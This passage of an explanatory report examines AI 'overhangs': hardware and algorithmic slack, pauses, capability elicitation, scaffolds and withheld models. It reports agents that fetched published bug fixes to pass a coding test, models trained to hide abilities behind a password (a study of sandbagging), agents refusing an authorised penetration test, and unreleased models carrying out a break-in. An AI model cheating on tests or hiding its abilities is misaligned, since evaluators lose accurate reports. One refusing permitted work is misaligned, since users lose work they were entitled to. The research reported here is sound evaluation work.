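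Greenblatt and Mallen use "hardware overhang" for another source of slack, chip production that could be switched to AI. A developer that had demonstrated a very capable AI could raise money and get factories to make AI chips instead of phone chips. When they wrote, shortly after the first reasoning models, AI took up about 15% of the most advanced production at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which left room for two or three more doublings. Some of that room has probably gone since. Switching a factory also takes time, so this slack allows fast growth over months or years but not an immediate increase in the size of a training run.

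A larger run also has to be worth doing. *Cruxes for overhang* asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same amount of computing power in 2018 would have been. It would probably have been a lot weaker, because researchers learned so much in between. By the same reasoning, a lab that suddenly did a run a hundred times larger than its last would waste some of the computing power on mistakes it would have caught in a run ten times larger.

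### How much better algorithms could get from the same chips

Greenblatt estimates that algorithms for language models have improved three- to fourfold a year, meaning that each year a developer needs only a quarter to a third as much computing power to train a model that performs equally well. He raised the estimate from threefold after a couple of models seemed to beat the trend, so it isn't a precise measurement.

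If the trend continues, two more years of progress in algorithms would let one of today's chips do work that now takes 9 to 16. Five years of progress would raise that to between about 240 and 1,000. An estimate of the overhang in algorithms therefore means little without a date. Someone who says that the same chips could do a thousand times more may only mean that research will continue for another five years.

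The overhang would be a reason to expect a jump if researchers could find several years' worth of improvements in a few weeks. The trend doesn't show whether they could, because it came from a growing workforce and about four times as much hardware each year. With a fixed number of chips, researchers would run fewer experiments and progress would be slower. Stein-Perlman adds that some improvements only help in larger training runs, so some of what researchers find in the next five years might be useless on today's chips.

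Trends in the price of running a model show how uncertain these estimates are. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level chosen. Cheaper chips and smaller models contribute to that fall, as well as better algorithms. Because the three quantities multiply, if a new method let a model do the same work with a tenth of the operations per token, the same cluster could run more than a million copies instead of 116,000.

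### Whether a pause builds up an overhang

Some people argue against slowing AI development on the grounds that it would leave too much hardware lying around. A government limits the size of training runs. Chips keep getting better and more numerous. When the limit goes, labs can immediately do runs that would otherwise have been years away, and AI improves so fast that safety researchers and everybody else have no time to adjust. (Others claim the opposite, that slowing down shrinks overhangs, usually with a different gap in mind.)

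*Cruxes for overhang* argues that a jump happens only if the limit ends suddenly (or labs find a way around it) and labs can then largely catch up with where they would have been. While the limit holds, labs can't do the larger training runs they are capable of. If labs only return to their old speed afterward, a two-year pause delays progress by two years without causing a jump.

A limit could end suddenly if it expired without being renewed, if a court struck it down, or if the government repealed it after a rival country demonstrated something alarming. Stein-Perlman thought a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable, and suggested that designers of a limit plan for what comes after it, for instance by letting the ceiling rise gradually.

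Catching up is harder than it sounds, partly because the lab has missed practice with middle-sized runs. A lab that has stood still for two years has also had less of the revenue, investment, research talent, useful data and faster research that better models bring. The claim also doesn't apply to every way of slowing down. A policy that makes computing more expensive, or that slows the spread of ideas between labs, doesn't leave behind a stockpile of cheap chips.

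The chip figures give a rough check on whether labs could catch up fully after a two-year pause. Without a pause, the largest training run would grow fivefold a year, making it 25 times larger after two years. If companies kept building data centres at the present rate during the pause, the largest site would grow about 11-fold. Labs could then do much larger runs than before, but to return to the trend in one step they would need to train for more than twice as long or link several sites. The 11-fold figure is a high estimate, because companies would have less reason to build sites for training runs that the law forbids.

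In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger imagined a worldwide five-year ban on AI progress and looked for precedents in other technologies. A precedent would be a technology that stopped progressing for outside reasons while its main input kept improving, then quickly returned to its old trend. He found none in several hundred graphs, drawn from a database of 135 cost and production records and from 21 case studies of sudden progress, or among technologies that governments had banned and then allowed again.

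The closest case was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry. Engines kept improving during the war, especially jet engines, but private buyers couldn't easily get those until after 1958. In 1963 a jet car broke the record for the first time, and for two years the record rose quickly. It didn't quite reach the old trend, and then it stalled again. Heninger points out that very few people put serious money into land speed records. If more had been at stake, somebody might well have built a jet car sooner, and the jump would have been smaller.

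The graph that looks most like an overhang is for optical cables, which improved steadily, paused, and then returned rapidly to the trend. The pause had a technical cause, because that generation of cable needed three big changes at once and most had needed only one. Particle accelerators have also advanced in bursts, as designs reached their limits and engineers came up with new ones. Neither case is much evidence about what happens when a government stops a technology and later allows it again. Alcohol is a better match in that respect, since the United States banned it from 1920 to 1933 while production methods improved elsewhere. Heninger found no usable data on costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

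He offers some reasons why catch-up growth might be rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Biologists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and replaced the ban with strict guidelines the next year, and the rules are still tighter than before the ban. A ban also scares off investors and students, and the students take longer to come back. It may also slow progress in the technology's inputs. Land speed records didn't affect the market for jet engines, but AI is one of the main reasons people buy the chips it runs on, so a ban on AI progress would slow progress in chips.

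One LessWrong reader of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* was not convinced, and wrote that all of its examples looked like good cases of overhang. Heninger replied that these were the cases that came closest to overhang without qualifying, and that the hundreds of other graphs looked nothing like overhang.

Another reader proposed warships. The naval treaty of 1922 stopped the great powers from building new battleship fleets. Aircraft kept improving, and after the treaties lapsed and war came, the United States built aircraft carriers quickly. The reader estimated that the American carrier fleet grew about eightfold between the start of the war and 1945, counting each small carrier as 30% of a large one. Heninger checked total tonnage and found signs of something similar for the American navy, perhaps also for the Italian one, and for none of the other great powers.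 But the tonnage data were poor, in places wrong by a factor of ten. He also thought that a navy's size mostly reflects how threatened a country feels. Another commenter agreed that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan. It's hard to see how to separate the treaty's effect from that of Pearl Harbor.

A more serious objection appeared in the comments on AI Impacts' site. For many technologies, the bottleneck is research on the technology itself, so a pause halts work on the bottleneck. For AI, the bottleneck might be computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. If so, a pause would affect AI differently from most of the technologies in the sample.

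Heninger's point about demand is a partial answer, and its strength depends on what the pause forbids. If it forbids all progress in AI, as in his example, chip makers lose much of their reason to improve. If it only limits the size of training runs, people can keep using existing models, and they currently want more tokens than the chips can supply, so chip sales might hold up rather well. When the limit ended, the chips would exist but would be busy running models, so labs would have to take them away from paying customers to use them for training.

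The several hundred graphs also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Most of the technologies in them were never paused from outside, so they couldn't show whether a pause leads to catch-up growth. Only a few cases are relevant, and one of them showed a partial burst of catch-up. Heninger still considers hardware overhang plausible and worth worrying about, but not the default, and he thinks AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. The evidence supports his warning against treating the jump as inevitable, but it doesn't help much in estimating how likely the jump is, especially after a limit on training alone.

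### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model (the long first stage of training, on a huge body of text) by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which chief executive Dario Amodei said that the time would go mainly into improving security and alignment, meaning how far the model shares its makers' aims. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

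The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate how long the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The calculation assumes that Anthropic pauses only pretraining and continues its research and development. Researchers can keep testing new algorithms and improving existing models, so most of the work that leads to more capable AI continues and there is little to catch up on. The result is therefore not evidence for the rapid catch-up described in the overhang argument, and it doesn't apply to a pause that also stopped research.

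The group's figures for a different measure fit this reading. Amodei also proposed that companies wait before using each new model for AI research, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland expects that applying this wait to every new model throughout a period of very fast progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A repeated 14-day wait therefore slows progress far more than a single 42-day delay, because it keeps every new model out of the research for two weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and estimated that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They say the delay isn't longer because researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly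 behind.

These figures all come from one model of how AI progress speeds up further AI progress, and Lifland says the waiting-period figures are medians of wide distributions. The assumption about research may also be a little off for Anthropic. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. If Anthropic loses some capabilities research as well as the six weeks of pretraining, dangerous capabilities should arrive somewhat later than the estimate of 2 to 3 days implies.

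## Estimating ability that has not been drawn out of a model

A model's abilities are harder to measure than the supply of chips, which anyone with the sales figures can count. Abilities only show up in tests, and the results depend on how hard the tester tries. An estimate of the elicitation gap therefore needs to state how much money, staff time, computing power and further training the tester may use.

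Further training is the hardest method to judge, because it can add new abilities as well as draw out existing ones. Suppose a model is very bad at bookkeeping, and a developer trains it on ten million corrected ledgers until it's good. If that counts as drawing out an ability the model already had, then almost every model has almost every ability, and people can claim any gap they like between what a model does and what it could do.

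### Drawing an ability out, or teaching it

Test scores alone don't show whether training drew out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. A model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start from the same score, and both can improve with training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* and propose measuring how much information a model takes in from its training examples.

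Before training on each example, record how much the right answer surprises the model, in bits. (An answer to which it gave a one-in-eight chance costs 3 bits, and one it was certain of costs nothing.) Then train on that example and go on to the next. At the end, measure the finished model's average surprise, f, on fresh examples. If s₁ is the surprise at the first example, s₂ at the second and so on, the excess description length is

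(s₁ − f) + (s₂ − f) + … + (sₙ − f).

Suppose two models both start at 3 bits per answer and finish at 0.5 after training on 1,000 ledger entries. One drops to 0.5 after ten entries, so its excess over that final level totals 10 × 2.5 = 25 bits. The other improves evenly over all 1,000, so its excess averages 1.25 bits and totals 1,250. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the slower model took in fifty times as much information. It seems to have learned bookkeeping from the entries, while the faster one probably learned only what the answers should look like. The difference matters for safety because people with few resources can bring out an ability that needs only a little data and computing power.

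The total number of bits depends on the training method and the order of the examples, and there is no agreed number at which drawing out an ability becomes teaching it. A stated budget is a cruder measure but easier to use. For example, somebody else can check the claim that "this model closes the books correctly 70% of the time, given $50 per attempt, two weeks of an engineer's work and 100 worked examples."

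Researchers can test elicitation methods on abilities they have deliberately hidden. Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do badly at certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without it. A few good demonstrations were often enough to recover it fully, and training on one locked ability could unlock others. They warn that the method may be unreliable where good demonstrations aren't available, for instance when the model is better at the task than any person who could demonstrate it. A deliberately hidden ability may also be easier to recover than one that no model has ever shown.

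### Raising the effort in steps

A reasonable procedure for measuring the gap goes like this:

1. Fix the exact version of the model and choose the tasks, keeping some of them aside.
2. Measure ordinary performance, with the prompts and software that most users have.
3. Raise the effort in steps: a better prompt, then tools, then a purpose-built scaffold, then more computing time per task, then a small amount of further training. Note what each step costs in money and staff time.
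4. Run every setup more than once, and plot performance against cost.
5. Run the best setup again on the tasks kept aside. The elicitation gap for that budget is this score minus ordinary performance on the same tasks.

The best score is a lower bound on the model's ability, since someone with a better scaffold may get a higher one. If scores level off, the methods tried so far have stopped helping, but a different method might still work.

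Even the lower bound can be too high if the model cheats. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested models on fixing real bugs in public software projects. In early runs with web access, 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from the project's own site. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

Chance also affects scores. In one cited study, ten runs of the same setup differed by up to 6 percentage points. A tester who tries ten scaffolds and reports the best score will therefore find a gap of several points even if the scaffolds are all equally good. This is why step 5 includes a second run.

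Safety testers usually want an upper bound on a model's abilities, because they have to decide whether it is too dangerous to release. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that to get one, the testers have to be better at drawing out those abilities than the people they stand in for. A hundred full-time contractors can probably do this better than the lone terrorists likely to misuse a model. But a developer probably can't assemble a team that matches the entire research community, which will keep improving scaffolds and training methods. The developer can rerun the tests as methods improve, and can respond to what it finds if the model has stayed on its servers, but it can't take the model back once the weights are public.

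Testers can also leave a safety margin by assuming that the model is somewhat better than their best result. The idea dates from the GPT-4 era, when Davidson and others (2023) wrote about improving models without retraining them and METR (2024) measured how much a modest amount of effort improved agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One of METR's agents, taken from a public software library, performed very poorly until staff added code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that ran for too long. Without those fixes, a tester would have mistaken a fault in the agent's software for a limit of the model.

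### The ARTEMIS study

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) has probably the best-known example of a scaffold that made existing models look much stronger. With a university's permission, the researchers had people and AI agents look for security weaknesses in its computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked them to work for at least ten hours. They also ran six existing agents and their own new scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns jobs to any number of sub-agents and a separate module checks findings before submission.

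Each valid finding earned points for its technical difficulty and severity. The better of the two ARTEMIS versions, which used a mixture of models, scored 95.2 and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its eleven submissions were valid.

That version can't show what the scaffold added, because no other agent used the same mixture of models. The other version ran on GPT-5 alone, and so did four of the existing agents, so the model is constant in this comparison:

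| Scaffold around GPT-5 | Score | Professionals outscored, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 53.2 | 5 |
| Codex | 38.6 | 2 |
| CyAgent | 19.4 | 0 |
| Incalmo | 0 (stalled early) | 0 |
| MAPTA | 0 (refused) | 0 |

The size of the elicitation gap depends on which agent's score counts as ordinary performance. ARTEMIS scored 2.7 times as much as CyAgent but only 1.4 times as much as Codex, OpenAI's widely used coding agent. Compared with MAPTA the ratio is infinite, but only because MAPTA refused the task, so it doesn't measure skill. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4, also refused and scored zero. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models and met no refusals, so Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to scaffolding and prompting. Incalmo attempted the task but stalled early because it followed a fixed sequence of steps.

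The comparison therefore mixes unwillingness, rigid software and differences in how well the working agents did. All three may matter to someone worried about misuse, since an attacker who gets around a refusal has gained something real. But if a model first refuses a task and later does it well, that doesn't show that anyone had underestimated its skill. Averaging those zeros into the score for "existing agents" would also make the scaffold look better than it is.

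The agents also ran for different lengths of time. Codex stopped on its own after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after just under two hours, while the score for ARTEMIS covers ten hours. Keeping a model working is part of a scaffold's purpose, but the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from organising the work better and how much from running longer.

On Cybench, a set of self-contained security puzzles, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6% and CyAgent with GPT-5 solved 45.9%. Lin and colleagues attribute that difference to chance. They say ARTEMIS helps the model with planning and follow-through, which short puzzles hardly require, but gives it no extra security knowledge. A tester who had run only the puzzles would have concluded that there was almost no gap between the two scaffolds.

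They also ran ARTEMIS again on four weaknesses that people had found and it had missed, this time with hints of varying strength. It found each of the four at least once, though it failed in more than half of the trials. They take this to mean that it has more trouble noticing what to look for than doing the technical work afterwards. That's plausible, but the hints came from people who already knew the answer, so an estimate that includes these results has to count those people's help among the resources used.

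In *Import AI 438*, Clark described the study as an example of "capability overhang" and concluded that today's systems are "under-elicited and more powerful than they appear". That seems right for GPT-5 on a large, messy network. The study is weak evidence about AI systems in general, because it covered one network with a few unrepeated runs, and the team that built the winning scaffold wrote the scoring system. The network's IT staff also knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

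### How much scaffolds add in 2026

Most of the 2026 measurements concern coding, where the gains from a better scaffold now look small. Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They also reran the same combinations unchanged, a control that earlier comparisons lacked.

No harness was consistently best. On the larger set of tasks, two harnesses scored within 5 points of each other in eight of twelve comparisons. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends far more instructions with every step. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness flipped about 13% of the results, but rerunning the same harness flipped about as many.

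In one exception, OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with a Qwen model. The gap was linked to answers that hit a length limit, which OpenCode didn't continue. In another, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks. The best scaffold for one model may therefore be a poor choice for another, so a tester should try several with each model.

Other studies report much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% on a small coding benchmark when testers swapped a specialised scaffold for a general one. In another, developers cut an agent's tools from fifteen to two and its success rate rose from 80% to 100%. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compares entries on the public leaderboard for SWE-bench, the bug-fixing benchmark that Liu and Han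 used. For models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. For scaffolds that appeared with several models, the median gap between the best and worst model was 12.0 points.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fitted a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks and found that the choice of AI model moved the score 5.2 times as much as the choice of scaffold, although the evidence above makes the two look equally important.

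A likely reason for the disagreement is that a bad scaffold can ruin a good model, while a good scaffold rarely improves much on a decent one. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A leaderboard that goes back years contains plenty of early and clumsy scaffolds, so its range from worst to best is wide. One company entered the same scaffold and model three times and solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks, presumably because its engineers kept improving the software. (The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic upgraded without renaming, so some of the rise may belong to the model.)

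The elicitation gap is measured from ordinary performance, so the range from the worst result to the best overstates it. For a popular coding agent in late 2026, switching to another well-built harness seems to add 0 to 5 points, with occasional exceptions. Strong models also have little room to improve on this benchmark, since Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93% to 95% of the larger task set in every harness.

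Coding may not be typical, because developers have put more work into it than into almost anything else. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured whether models rank in a similar order under different scaffolds, with higher scores meaning more agreement. The score was 0.85 on a benchmark about reproducing research results and 0.15 on one about using websites, though the second estimate is very uncertain. The paper also found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without increasing the number it solves.

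Even given that finding, crediting a model with every task it solves in any scaffold can overstate its ability. In Liu and Han's reruns, the tasks that only one harness solved were different from those that only it had solved in the first run, so much of the apparent extra ability was luck.

### What better prompts and more computing time add

Changing the prompt takes the least effort of any way to draw out a model's ability, and it is sometimes very effective. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) found that small models beat large ones on 115 of 1,485 problems. When he told the large models to keep their answers short, their accuracy on those 115 problems rose by 26 percentage points.

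The models were older open ones, and he had picked the problems because large models did badly on them, so scores had much more room to rise than to fall. The 115 problems are 7.7% of the total, so a 26-point gain on them raises the overall score by about 2 points if the instruction doesn't lower scores on the other problems. It might well lower some, since it didn't close the gap at all on the reading-comprehension problems.

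More computing time can produce much larger gains. The simplest way to use it is to let the model try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, and something can reliably pick out a correct answer, then the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 10% chance per attempt, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of success.

But a 10% average can also mean that the model always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case 20 attempts at each task still give 10%. A tester needs the success rate on each task to tell which case applies. The formula also assumes a reliable way to check whether an attempt succeeded. A good set of tests may provide this for software, but there is usually no reliable check for company accounts.

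On the accounting benchmark described earlier, Claude Fable 5 gained an average of about 7.7 points for each doubling of its budget, while Muse Spark gained less than one. Those averages come from only two budgets, so they don't show where either model's gains level off. A tester would want results at several more budgets, both between and above the ones tested.

A setup can also cost more without making the model think more. Liu and Han cite a benchmark on which one model scored 57.8% in one harness and 52.1% in another, even though the second harness fed it 65 times as much text. In their own tests, the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest for some models and three to four times as much for another. The plot's horizontal axis should therefore show the total cost of each setup, not just the number of attempts, and where possible split that cost between the text the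 model reads and the text it writes.

### The 2025 dispute over the size of the gap

In a 2025 LessWrong post, *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, Gabriel Alfour argued that people didn't know most of what GPT-3 could do when it came out, and learned it over the following years through better prompts, better scaffolds and closer study. He thought current models probably have a lot of untapped ability too, because companies race to build the next model and put far less effort into understanding the current one. Safety policies built on "red lines", levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised to act, would then trigger too late, because a model's untapped abilities may already be far past the line by the time a test shows the model has reached it. He added that people tend to treat unknown abilities as if they didn't exist.

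A commenter replied that the elicitation gap had probably shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, and it should do a fairly good job of drawing out whatever ability a model has on the kinds of tasks it practises. The commenter accepted that models might be underperforming on messier work where success is hard to check, but suggested a rough limit: assume that with better elicitation they would do as well on messy tasks as on the tasks they practise. If a model passes 90% of its coding tasks and 50% of equally hard office tasks, elicitation could add about 40 points at most. (Deciding what counts as "equally hard" is the difficult part.)

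The commenter thought that spending vast amounts on computing time, comparable to human wages or more, might be like moving forward 6 to 12 months, though the cost would make it rather impractical. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, six months is 1.4 doublings and twelve months is 2.8, so the model could handle tasks between 2.6 and 7 times as long. That is a substantial gap, but it depends on the commenter's guess. The commenter had also said that GPT-5's highest setting was already expensive and probably not a terrible use of computing power. Another reader objected that this doesn't show that there are no much better uses.

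The two sides were partly answering different questions. When someone asked Alfour whether the overhang was growing or just existed, he said that it had grown in some respects and shrunk in others, and that his main point was that people consistently underestimate it. The overhang can be shrinking and still be larger than the people writing safety policies assume. Even the commenter thought it quite plausible, for example, that a decent amount of elicitation effort could make models considerably more useful for building bioweapons, which would make models with public weights more dangerous than they seem.

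They also disagreed about what counts as elicitation. Another reader took reasoning models as evidence that earlier models had a lot of ability that further training could draw out. But one reply said that xAI used about as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on its first stage of training. The earlier models had an enormous gap if that much further training counts as elicitation. If elicitation means only prompts, tools and light further training, much of what the reasoning models gained was new ability, and the earlier gap was much smaller.

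One reader proposed a test that avoids some of these problems, which is to ask whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could perform at today's level with maximum elicitation. If they could, the gap is at least as large as the progress made since. Evidence from coding suggests that new scaffolds alone wouldn't be enough. Liu and Han cite a study that ran one fixed model in 35 consecutive releases of the same harness and found no significant improvement, while the amount of text used nearly doubled. However, the same study reports that popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, so 35 releases might cover less than three weeks. Nobody in the thread named an old model that had caught up. When a reader asked for a concrete task that current models failed and better elicitation would solve, Alfour listed methods instead. He said that people would know much more about what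 to do with models in three years, just as they already knew more than they had three years earlier.

For coding, the commenter's view has held up better so far. ARTEMIS supports Alfour's view for long and messy work, because the same scaffold made a large difference on a real network but no clear difference on puzzles. The accounting benchmark supports the commenter's view, since a more elaborate scaffold barely helped even though that work is also messy. The gap seems to vary so much between kinds of work that a single figure for "AI" would be misleading.

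### Whether neglected agents store up later progress

If people have neglected a way of getting more out of models, somebody may eventually notice and get the gains quickly. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applied this argument to agents in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). Companies were then investing billions of dollars in larger language models. If they were spending only millions on turning those models into agents, he wrote, a small extra investment could greatly improve performance, and the neglected improvements would pile up like "dry tinder". Improving agents early would use up the easy gains, he argued, so progress would be slower later, when AI was more powerful and more dangerous.

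He roughly estimated that speeding up AI progress by one day now, by improving agents, would slow later progress by about half a day, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day of safety work will be worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, because researchers will be able to study systems much closer to the ones they worry about.

If a day now is worth 1 and a later day is worth 2, the speed-up loses a day worth 1 and gives back half a later day, also worth 1, so the net benefit is zero. In general, if the speed-up gives back a fraction g of a day and later days are worth v times as much, the net benefit is gv − 1. With v = 2, it is −1 at the bottom of his range for g and +0.8 at the top, so the sign depends on a number he could only guess. He expected later time to be worth even more for policy work, and if v is 4, getting back half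 a day gives a net gain of 1.

Christiano said it was unclear whether faster progress on agents was good or bad overall. He leaned slightly towards good, but for a separate reason. Agents that work in steps people can read seemed safer to him than larger models that don't. He still advised against deliberately speeding up agents to improve safety.

The half day applies only to a neglected area. As he notes, speeding up everything by a day brings powerful AI forward by exactly a day, so the average amount given back across all kinds of progress must be zero. For areas that already get heavy investment, the amount is less than zero. Agents were plausibly neglected in 2023, but coding agents no longer are. Several companies sell them and update them daily, so an extra day of progress there probably gives back much less than half a day. His argument now fits better with work that has had much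 less attention, such as running a small business or operating ordinary office software through a screen. Several replies to Alfour's post identified the same kinds of work as areas where a bit more effort on scaffolds and training might help a lot.

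## Estimating ability that is withheld, not built into products, or not used

Testers can know exactly what a model can do even when few people benefit from it. The developer may not have released the model (a release gap), there may be no product built around the ability (a product gap), or people may have the product but not use it (a use gap). Estimating each gap requires different data.

### Models that developers hold back

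In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software security flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

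The size of the gap depended on the test. WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models, repeats scores that Anthropic published. On the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Mythos Preview scored 93.9% and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, scored 80.8%, a gap of 13 points. On the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, they scored 97.6% and 42.3%, a gap of 55 points. The 13-point gap understates the difference in coding because the older model was already near the top of the scale. Mythos Preview failed about a third as many coding tasks as Opus 4.6.

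Both comparisons are between two Anthropic models. For a customer who could buy from any company, the relevant comparison is between Mythos Preview and the best model on sale, and that gap may well have been smaller.

Access widened in stages. On 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The unofficial site mythos.one describes Fable 5 as the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which stayed restricted, except that Fable 5 passes risky requests, for example about cybersecurity or biology, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. People with ordinary uses, such as bookkeeping, therefore waited nine weeks after the April announcement for a model of this class, while those who wanted to look for security flaws had to wait longer. In October Anthropic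 introduced three levels of access that security professionals could apply for.

Nine weeks of ordinary progress is a small advantage. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, it lengthens the tasks a model can handle by a factor of about 1.4. A model that jumps ahead of the trend gives its owners a bigger advantage, and Anthropic had also been using Mythos Preview for some weeks before it told anyone.

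*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) describes a gap that may last longer. More than two dozen sources described debates inside the two companies about models far more powerful than the public ones. Many employees no longer believed anyone could release these models safely, and one proposal was to keep future frontier models (the most capable ones) in-house permanently. At the end of November, Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This was one of the voluntary steps in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

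This many sources are good evidence that a release gap exists, but nobody can work out its size from "far more powerful". The sources are anonymous, and some insiders want their employers to stop training new models altogether. For public evidence, Mills points to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic mathematician produced with an unreleased research version of Claude. That result is astonishing, but it took a model, a mathematician and a computing budget together.

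The budget matters because insiders can spend far more on each problem. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, estimates that a 36-hour research run inside a lab uses about 31 million tokens. Someone who pushed a $200-a-month subscription to its limit would get about 3 million in the same time. At list prices the lab's run costs roughly $1,250, and many outsiders could pay that to run a released model for just as long. A fair estimate of the release gap gives both models the same budget, so that a tenfold difference in spending isn't mistaken for a difference between the models.

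A withheld model can still affect the outside world. Mills notes that unreleased models carried out the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Companies could also keep a model internal and sell products based on its work in science or business, in which case its effects would spread while the release gap stayed wide.

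### Abilities without a product

In the spring of 2026 Boris Cherny told Platformer that the product overhang he had noticed before building Claude Code was still there.

Measuring such a gap means holding the model fixed, changing the product, and seeing how much more people get done. Claude Code comes fairly close to a natural experiment, because the same model that completed lines of code in other products could write and run whole programs in a terminal. But the evidence is about how quickly Anthropic's engineers adopted it, and nobody reported how much more work they finished. The interviewer had read that half of them were using it within five days. They were also among the most willing testers one could find.

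One of Cherny's newer examples shows how a limit in the model can be mistaken for a limit in the product. Cowork is an Anthropic product that lets Claude operate a whole computer. Cherny tries it with each new model, and it had usually done a passable job of booking his travel. On a recent attempt, it worked for a couple of hours and booked eight flights and five hotels, with one mistake, a hotel at around $5,000 a night. Someone who had watched the earlier attempts might have concluded that Claude needed a better travel product. If the new model made the difference, as Cherny's account suggests, then the earlier models had lacked the ability and there was no product gap to close.

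Stellar Moments, a site that summarises podcasts, reports Cherny as saying that custom software around a model might improve its performance by 10% to 20%, and that the next model then wipes out the gain. If that's right, part of a product gap closes without anyone working on the product. The new model also has abilities that no product uses yet, which may be why the gap has felt the same size to him for a year and a half.

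For coding, the scaffold comparisons in 2026 suggest that little of the gap is left. The larger gap may be in products for groups, as Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI at work, argues in *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026). He says AI companies have built tools for one person working with one AI or directing many agents, so a firm of 10,000 people ends up with 10,000 private accounts and no advantage from being a firm. In June Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which puts Claude into the workplace chat program Slack as a member of the team. When Mollick's team tried it, Claude took orders from everybody, started threads and produced a great deal of material, and nobody knew what its role was.

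### OpenAI's usage data

OpenAI's January 2026 report on the capability overhang tries to measure the use gap by counting reasoning tokens, the words and pieces of words that a reasoning model writes while working through a problem before it answers. Models usually write more of them for harder questions, so OpenAI treats the count as a sign of how demanding people's requests are. It calls the count "thinking capabilities", which makes an amount of computation sound like a set of skills.

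Among people on the same $20-a-month plan, a heavy user (at the 95th percentile) uses 7 times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. Per message the ratio is almost 3. Dividing one by the other suggests that heavy users also send a bit more than twice as many messages, so a good part of the 7 comes from asking more often rather than asking harder questions. (The division is rough, because the people with the highest totals needn't be the ones with the most demanding messages.)

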